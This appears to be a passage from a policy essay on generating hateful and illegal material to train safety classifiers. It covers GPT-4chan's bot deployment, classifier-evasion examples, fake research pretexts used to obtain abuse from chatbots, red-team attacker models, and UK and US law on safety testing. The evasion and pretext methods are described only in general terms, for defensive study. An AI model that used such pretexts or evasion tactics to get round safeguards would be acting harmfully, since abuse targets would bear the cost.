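However, abusers also need the dataset less than they did. Even Mistral 7B, a free and now fairly old model, readily wrote hate speech when *ToxiLab*'s researchers prompted it. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz spent only $269.80 generating their synthetic data. Vidgen and colleagues' conclusion therefore still seems right, but mainly because abusers can get a large supply of insults cheaply without downloading a research dataset.

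A more serious concern is that the examples could help people evade moderation. Texts that fool one classifier often fool others, and Hartvigsen and colleagues showed that sentences from their ALICE method could get past five publicly available systems. An abuser can use such examples immediately, while a platform benefits only after retraining its classifier. But people can already test ways to evade moderation on the platform itself, and many of their tricks, such as misspelling a slur, are common knowledge.

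Hartvigsen and colleagues accept that somebody could use their methods to spread machine-written hate. They reply that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away", and that their work gives researchers a chance to push back against harm to minorities. They are right that abusers would not stop if researchers did. That is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that every product of the research should be public. Classifier developers can use a labelled dataset directly, and few need the generator that wrote it. The generator is also more dangerous, because it can write unlimited abuse about any target the user chooses. *ToxiLab* acknowledges that its fine-tuned generators could be misused and restricts access to them.

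### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a model that generates toxic text. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on posts from 4chan's politics board. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that the training data contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan and called it "the most horrible model on the internet".

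He then used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users. In one day the bots left more than 15,000 replies, over a tenth of all posts on the board, according to The Next Web. After another day, they had made more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

Kilcher also released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download it. Andrey Kurenkov writes in The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine, that Kilcher had contacted the site beforehand and had warned in the documentation against using the model in the real world without strict limits. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had shared copies elsewhere.

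Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that they included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories called Kilcher's actions "a clear example of irresponsible practice". They accepted that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but objected to how Kilcher had used his. Emily Dinan and Bertie Vidgen both signed, although their own projects had asked people to write abuse to train classifiers.

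One critic of the release, Google researcher Dustin Tran, did not support the statement. He opposed unrestricted deployment but called a letter condemning one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that users of that board expect bots and offensive language, and that the posts had only confused them. He also asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that his model had caused or was likely to cause, and that an existing model could not cause. He conceded that publishing information always has some effect but doubted that the effect was significant in this case.

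Kilcher's point about existing models has some merit, since GPT-J could already write abuse with the right prompt. But GPT-4chan wrote it readily, which saved an abuser the work of fine-tuning. The lack of a documented case of harm within days of the release is weak evidence of safety, because victims of anonymous abuse can rarely tell which model wrote it. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's defence to publishing a malware toolkit and calling it harmless because nobody had yet shown any damage.

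The benefits of GPT-4chan were also unclear. Kilcher pointed out that it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov replied that both models did worse than random guessing in the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning could have raised the score just by making the answers more random. He agreed that researchers could use the model to create training data for hate speech detectors, as they had with other generators.

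That possible use could justify training the model, but not the rest of the project. The bots exposed people to abuse without their consent, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Researchers could also have used the model without a public release. Kilcher asked them to contact him for the records of the bots' conversations and could have done the same for the model. ToxiGen's developers had already required people to fill in a form before downloading the dataset.

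### What the targeted groups are owed

A dataset can wrong people even if no abuser uses it. Its developers produce thousands of insults about a group, usually without asking any of its members. Kirk and colleagues warn of "dehumanisation-by-datafication", in which researchers treat hateful text as abstract material and forget that it concerns real people. The danger is greater when the researchers come from a different background. Kirk and colleagues also cite scholars who argue that people who suffer a harm are best placed to define it, and that those with the most privilege are poorly equipped to recognise it.

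In Vidgen and colleagues' team, the people who decided what counted as convincing hatred of Black people were mostly white. Of the 20 annotators, 70% identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as belonging to two or more ethnic groups. None identified as only Black, although Black people were the most common target in the dataset, with 2,278 entries. Some annotators did have personal experience of the subject, since 65% were women, the second most common target, and many had experienced online abuse.

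Hartvigsen and colleagues say they ultimately aim to shift power towards the targets of oppression, so they left out groups that have historically held power, such as white and heterosexual people. However, this aim does not in itself give the targeted groups a say, and the choice of 13 minorities reflects an American point of view. The team acknowledges that its annotations might not capture the full complexity of people's experiences.

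Leaving a group out can also harm it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish hyper-visibility, when a dataset contains too many negative portrayals of a group, from hypo-visibility, when the group is missing and language technology doesn't account for it. Refusing to write any text about a small minority would avoid insulting its members but could protect them less well. Balanced datasets reduce both problems because they add harmless sentences about the group as well as hateful ones.

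No developer can get consent from every member of a group, and members will disagree. A developer can still ask some members, or organisations that represent them, whether they want the dataset, which kinds of abuse it should cover and who should have access. HateCheck's developers consulted NGO workers, which shows that some consultation is practical. Consultation matters most before publication, because a public dataset wrongs its targets more than a private one does, and members of the group bear most of the risk if the text spreads.

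### Is some text wrong to make at all?

Some people would object to manufactured hate speech even if it were kept perfectly secure and its targets had agreed to it. On this view, a hateful sentence is bad in itself, and a developer should not produce 137,000 of them for any purpose. Kirk and colleagues partly agree, holding that harmful content is a harm in itself as well as a cause of further harm. But they call it "untenable" to avoid all research that carries a risk of harm, because harmful text already exists in many datasets and in the world. Both claims can be true if producing hateful text is wrong but a large enough benefit can outweigh that wrong.

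Another reply is that writing a sentence doesn't always mean asserting it. A historian who quotes racist propaganda to explain it does not insult anyone in the way its author did. Similarly, a developer who generates a hateful sentence and labels it "toxic" presents it as an example of what to reject. This defence works as long as the label stays with the text, but if the text leaks onto the web without its label, readers will see only the insult.

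The defence does not work for text that is harmful whatever its author intended. Accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon are just as useful to a terrorist if a safety team wrote them, and a sexual story about a real child wrongs that child whatever label the developer attaches. The case for an absolute ban is much stronger for these kinds of text than for ordinary hate speech. For weapons, a developer might avoid the worst of the danger, because the instructions may not need to work for a guard model to learn to block others like them. Leaving out a crucial step or including deliberate errors could make them much less useful to anyone who stole them.

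## What safeguards have developers used, and what does the law forbid?

Developers have tried to reduce these harms at every stage, from hiring annotators to publishing the dataset. Few seem to have measured whether their precautions work, so the evidence comes mostly from how the safeguards were designed and from cases where one failed. Careful handling may not be enough for sexual material about children, because making it can be a crime whatever the purpose.

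### Pay, training and exposure

Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators well above the living wage for four months of flexible work, including training and meetings. They paid by the hour rather than per text, so an annotator who slowed down after a disturbing entry didn't lose money.

Two experts in online hate supervised the 20 annotators and updated the written guidelines after each round. The team also followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring annotators' well-being.

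A small group of annotators is easier to look after, but each person handles more abuse. The 22,262 hateful entries averaged about 1,100 per annotator, or roughly 65 a week, and annotators also had to check one another's work. Spreading the entries over 200 people would cut the average to about 110, but two experts could not supervise that many closely. A developer can instead limit the hours each person spends on abusive text and alternate it with harmless text. About half of the entries in the last three rounds were harmless, which may have given the annotators some relief, although many of those were edited versions of hateful sentences.

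These measures are sensible, but the project had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much distress they prevented. Fair pay is the easiest to defend because workers benefit from it even if the text is just as disturbing.

### Limits on what gets written

A company that keeps a helpful-only model for internal use can limit access to certain staff and log their requests. These controls matter even if staff are honest, because such a model can give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions, as OpenAI's did. However, outsiders usually can't check how well a company enforces its own rules.

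Researchers can avoid some dangerous content by using a harmless stand-in. Li, Tang and colleagues used invented drugs in their experiments, so even a successful attack on their models could not teach anyone to poison a real person. Stand-ins are good for comparing training methods, but they can't show whether a finished classifier will block questions about real chemicals. Developers still need some realistic tests for that, which they can keep private.

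Hartvigsen and colleagues produced as much harmless text as toxic text. This safeguard has better evidence behind it than most, but it protects people only from the classifier's mistakes, because an abuser who obtains the dataset can delete the harmless half.

Human checks catch many wrong labels. Across Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds, annotators sent about 3,700 entries to the experts for review, equal to 9% of the final dataset. In the first round alone, the experts threw out 385 entries as entirely wrong. After finishing the paper, the team still found 18 minimal edits that had failed to reverse the label as intended. That is a tiny share of the dataset, and the team had checked far more of its data than most developers of machine-written datasets can.

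The same project also protected the people whose posts had inspired its entries. Annotators never entered text they had found online, and they had to substantially change anything based on a real post. This serves the same purpose as having a model rewrite collected posts but takes much more work.

### Controls on release

The mildest control is a content warning, such as the one at the top of Hartvigsen and colleagues' paper. It lets readers decide whether to continue and prepare themselves if they do. It doesn't protect annotators, whose job is to read the text, and it may help abusers find toxic text.

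Some developers release a dataset only on request. ToxiGen's download form gives its developers, Hartvigsen and colleagues, a record of who asked for the data, and may deter people who are merely curious. But they also published their code and all the example sentences they used as prompts, and they note that their methods could work with any generator that writes like a person. Someone could therefore put the same sentences into a different model and produce similar statements without filling in the form.

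Openness also has benefits. Vidgen and colleagues published their data, code and annotation guidelines, and gave each entry an anonymous ID for its annotator. Other researchers can use these IDs to study whether a classifier has learned one annotator's writing habits, which would be difficult if the team had shared only a finished model. The right amount of access therefore depends on how much the material would help an abuser, and a generator would help more than a dataset.

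Restrictions have to be in place before the first download, because people can pass on their copies, as they did with GPT-4chan. A licence that bans harmful uses can influence a company or university that has a reputation to protect and could be sued, but an anonymous harasser has little reason to obey it.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is meant to keep a dataset out of the training data of later models. The developer puts the same string in every file, and anyone assembling a training set can search for it and drop the documents that contain it. The string is long and random, so the chance of it appearing in other text by accident is negligible.

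A marker string keeps text out of later models only if later developers search for the string and it is still attached to the text. If someone copies 50 insults from a file into a forum post without the string, the search won't find them. Adding the string to every example would help, but the developer would then have to remove it before training a classifier, or the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity. The string would also need to be in the harmless examples. A marker string takes little effort to add, so it is worth including, but it can't guarantee that the text will stay out of later models.

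### A research purpose that nobody can check

A developer without a helpful-only model may ask a commercial chatbot for hateful examples and explain that they are for training a classifier. The provider usually can't tell whether this is true, because a harasser can type the same explanation. Asking for more detail doesn't help much, since a chatbot could write the harasser a convincing research plan.

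The contents of a request are some evidence of its purpose. Someone training a classifier needs harmless examples as well as hateful ones, a label for each, and good coverage of many groups, while someone who wants to harass a colleague needs only insults, probably about one kind of person. A request for a balanced, labelled set is therefore more plausibly meant for training a classifier, but an abuser who knows this can ask for the whole set and use only the hateful examples.

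The provider has to decide how to answer everyone who might send the same message. Suppose 10,000 people ask for examples to train a classifier and 1% of them are lying. If the provider agrees, 9,900 people get useful data and 100 get some insults they could have got from a free model, so agreeing may well do more good than harm. But if the request is for working instructions for a chemical weapon, one success among the 100 could be catastrophic, and the honesty of the other 9,900 does not make up for it. The stated purpose should therefore count for more when the text would do little harm if misused.

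Instead of fully agreeing or refusing, a provider can give an answer that is less useful to an abuser. It can write about a group in general but not about a named person, or describe the features of a hateful message without writing one. A description is enough to draft guidelines for annotators, but not to train a classifier, which requires actual examples.

A provider can check who a customer is more easily than why they want the text. It can confirm that the customer works for a university or a safety company, have them sign a contract, and investigate if the text later appears somewhere it shouldn't. These steps don't prove what the customer intends, but they make misuse riskier for the customer. They also favour large institutions over independent researchers and small charities, some of which may know more about the abuse in question.

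### The UK's plan for authorised testers

Under UK law it is a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including images generated by AI. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), developers could be criminally liable even if they created the images to test a model's safety. A company could therefore break the law by testing whether its image generator would produce such material.

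In November 2025, the government proposed a defence for testers. In a letter titled *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, explains that the proposal also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Hanson told the House of Lords that any authorisation would come with strict conditions and that Parliament would have to approve the detailed regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

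The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as a possible tester alongside AI developers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that testers could examine models before release. The scheme would permit these tests but not require them, so a developer could choose not to test. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* quotes Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, who welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory.

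The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, according to the government's web page on the Act. Parts of it were still not in force in August. The table summarises the provisions that matter most to testers.

| Provision | What it does | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 72 | Makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating sexual abuse images of children, with up to five years in prison | Not yet in force |
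| Section 99 | Makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, with up to three years in prison | In force since 29 June |
| Section 111 | Lets the government create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June, but has no effect without regulations |
| Section 112 | Lists the offences that the defence can cover | In force since 29 June |

Section 111 protects no one until the government makes regulations that set out the defence and then authorises particular testers. The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, allow the government to withdraw it, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The government does not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a developer who created an abuse image for a test today would be taking a serious legal risk.

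### Testing a model is different from training a detector

The planned defence also has a narrower purpose than many classifier developers would want. Section 111 covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether technology was made to create illegal material or could be used to create it. Asking an image generator for an abuse image to see whether it refuses would clearly fit. Generating 10,000 abuse images to train a detector would not seem to, because a detector does not create anything.

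It is less clear whether an authorised tester could keep the images from a legitimate test and use them to train a detector. The words "in connection with" might cover this. An earlier version of the clause expressly mentioned retaining information from tests, but section 111 does not. The regulations could settle this by setting out how long testers can keep images and how they can use them.

The new offence in section 72 could also apply to red teams once it comes into force. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who adapt models to produce abuse images. But a safety team might adapt a model in this way to see how easily a criminal could. The section covers a program that "facilitates" the creation of such images as well as one that creates them. It might therefore also cover an attacker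 model trained to write prompts that get past an image generator's safeguards, even though that model writes only text.

Section 72 includes a defence for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety team could try to rely on it, but would have to prove its purpose in court. Authorisation in advance would offer much more certainty. According to the factsheet, the government could use the testing defence to let organisations possess these tools for suitable work, such as finding out what the tools can do.

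Some of the offences listed in section 112 apply to writing, including publishing an obscene article, which can be a text, and possessing anything that contains advice on sexually abusing children. The second offence is a particular problem for developers of guard models, who often have a helpful-only model write harmful answers to harmful requests. If the model fully answers a request for advice on grooming a child, the developer may possess illegal advice. The 2026 act extends this offence to advice on making AI-generated abuse images, so a developer could commit it by generating text, even without generating any images.

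The list does not include the offences of stirring up racial hatred or possessing terrorist information, so the planned defence would not cover them. The government can add offences to the list by regulation. A UK authorisation would also not protect against prosecution in another country.

### The United States: a narrow right to private possession

US law treats sexual images of real and imaginary children differently, but a recent appeal shows that this difference does little to help developers. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accused a software engineer of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and of sending some to a minor. They accepted that the images showed no actual child, but the charges still included producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children.

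The district court dismissed the possession charge, and in August 2026 the appeal judges agreed. They based the decision on three rulings by the Supreme Court:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) established a right to possess obscene material privately at home.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed governments to ban the possession of sexual images of real children, even at home.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the government's arguments for extending such a ban to images in which no real child appears.

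The judges were concerned about where these rulings draw the line, now that generated images can look almost exactly like photographs. But they held that only the Supreme Court could move it.

The decision gives a safety team very little legal protection, because it concerns possession at home rather than on a company's servers. The charges of producing and distributing the images remain, and a tester who generates an image has produced it. The judges also considered only the facts of this case, in which the government had conceded that no real child was involved. A company whose model was trained on photographs from the web may be unable to rule out that an image resembles a real child.

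Under the Supreme Court's definition, a work is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value when taken as a whole. A carefully controlled dataset for training a detector could have scientific value, so a developer might argue that its test images are not obscene. But the developer would have to make that argument after being charged, and could lose. Writing stories instead of generating images doesn't remove the risk, because the definition also covers works that describe sexual conduct in words.

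### How to detect abuse images without making them

Platforms need detectors for this material even though their developers can't freely create examples. The oldest method avoids this problem because it needs no training. Police or a charity calculate a digital fingerprint for each known abuse image, and a program compares the fingerprints of new files with that list. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files. According to the factsheet, a border officer can scan a device for matches in about 15 seconds and gets an alert without having to see the image, so the method also protects the people doing the work.

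A fingerprint can only identify an image that somebody has already found, so a newly generated image has no match. This gap is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with about 13 the year before.

Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has finalised rules requiring large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse images in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms' engineers will not be free to generate such images to train the detectors they will need.

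Developers can train a classifier on real abuse images without ever receiving them. An organisation that lawfully holds such images, such as a police force, can run the developer's training program on its own computers and hand over only the trained classifier. The classifier may miss generated images if they look different from photographs, though this should become less of a problem as generated images become more realistic. The method also reuses pictures of real victims, who may not have agreed to it, so it needs strict control over who can run the training and what leaves the organisation.

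Another solution is to divide the task into parts that need only legal examples. A developer can train one classifier to recognise sexual content, using lawful images of adults, and another to estimate age from ordinary photographs. The system sends an image for review if it scores high for both sexual content and the likelihood that the person is a child. A simple rule might multiply the two scores and compare the result with a threshold, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.72.

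The same method works for text, with one classifier for sexual content and one for references to children. But two high scores do not prove that the sexual content is about the child. A message in which a couple discuss their sex life and then arrange to collect their son from school would score high on both. Age is also hard to judge near the legal limit, where a mistake in either direction has serious consequences. People therefore need to check uncertain cases, which still exposes some moderators to abusive material.

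Developers can reduce false alarms by generating near-misses, most of which are legal. For a text classifier, these could include sex education, medical questions from parents, advice on recognising grooming, and non-graphic accounts by adults who survived abuse. A language model can write thousands of these without describing any abuse in detail, and they train the classifier not to block people trying to protect children.
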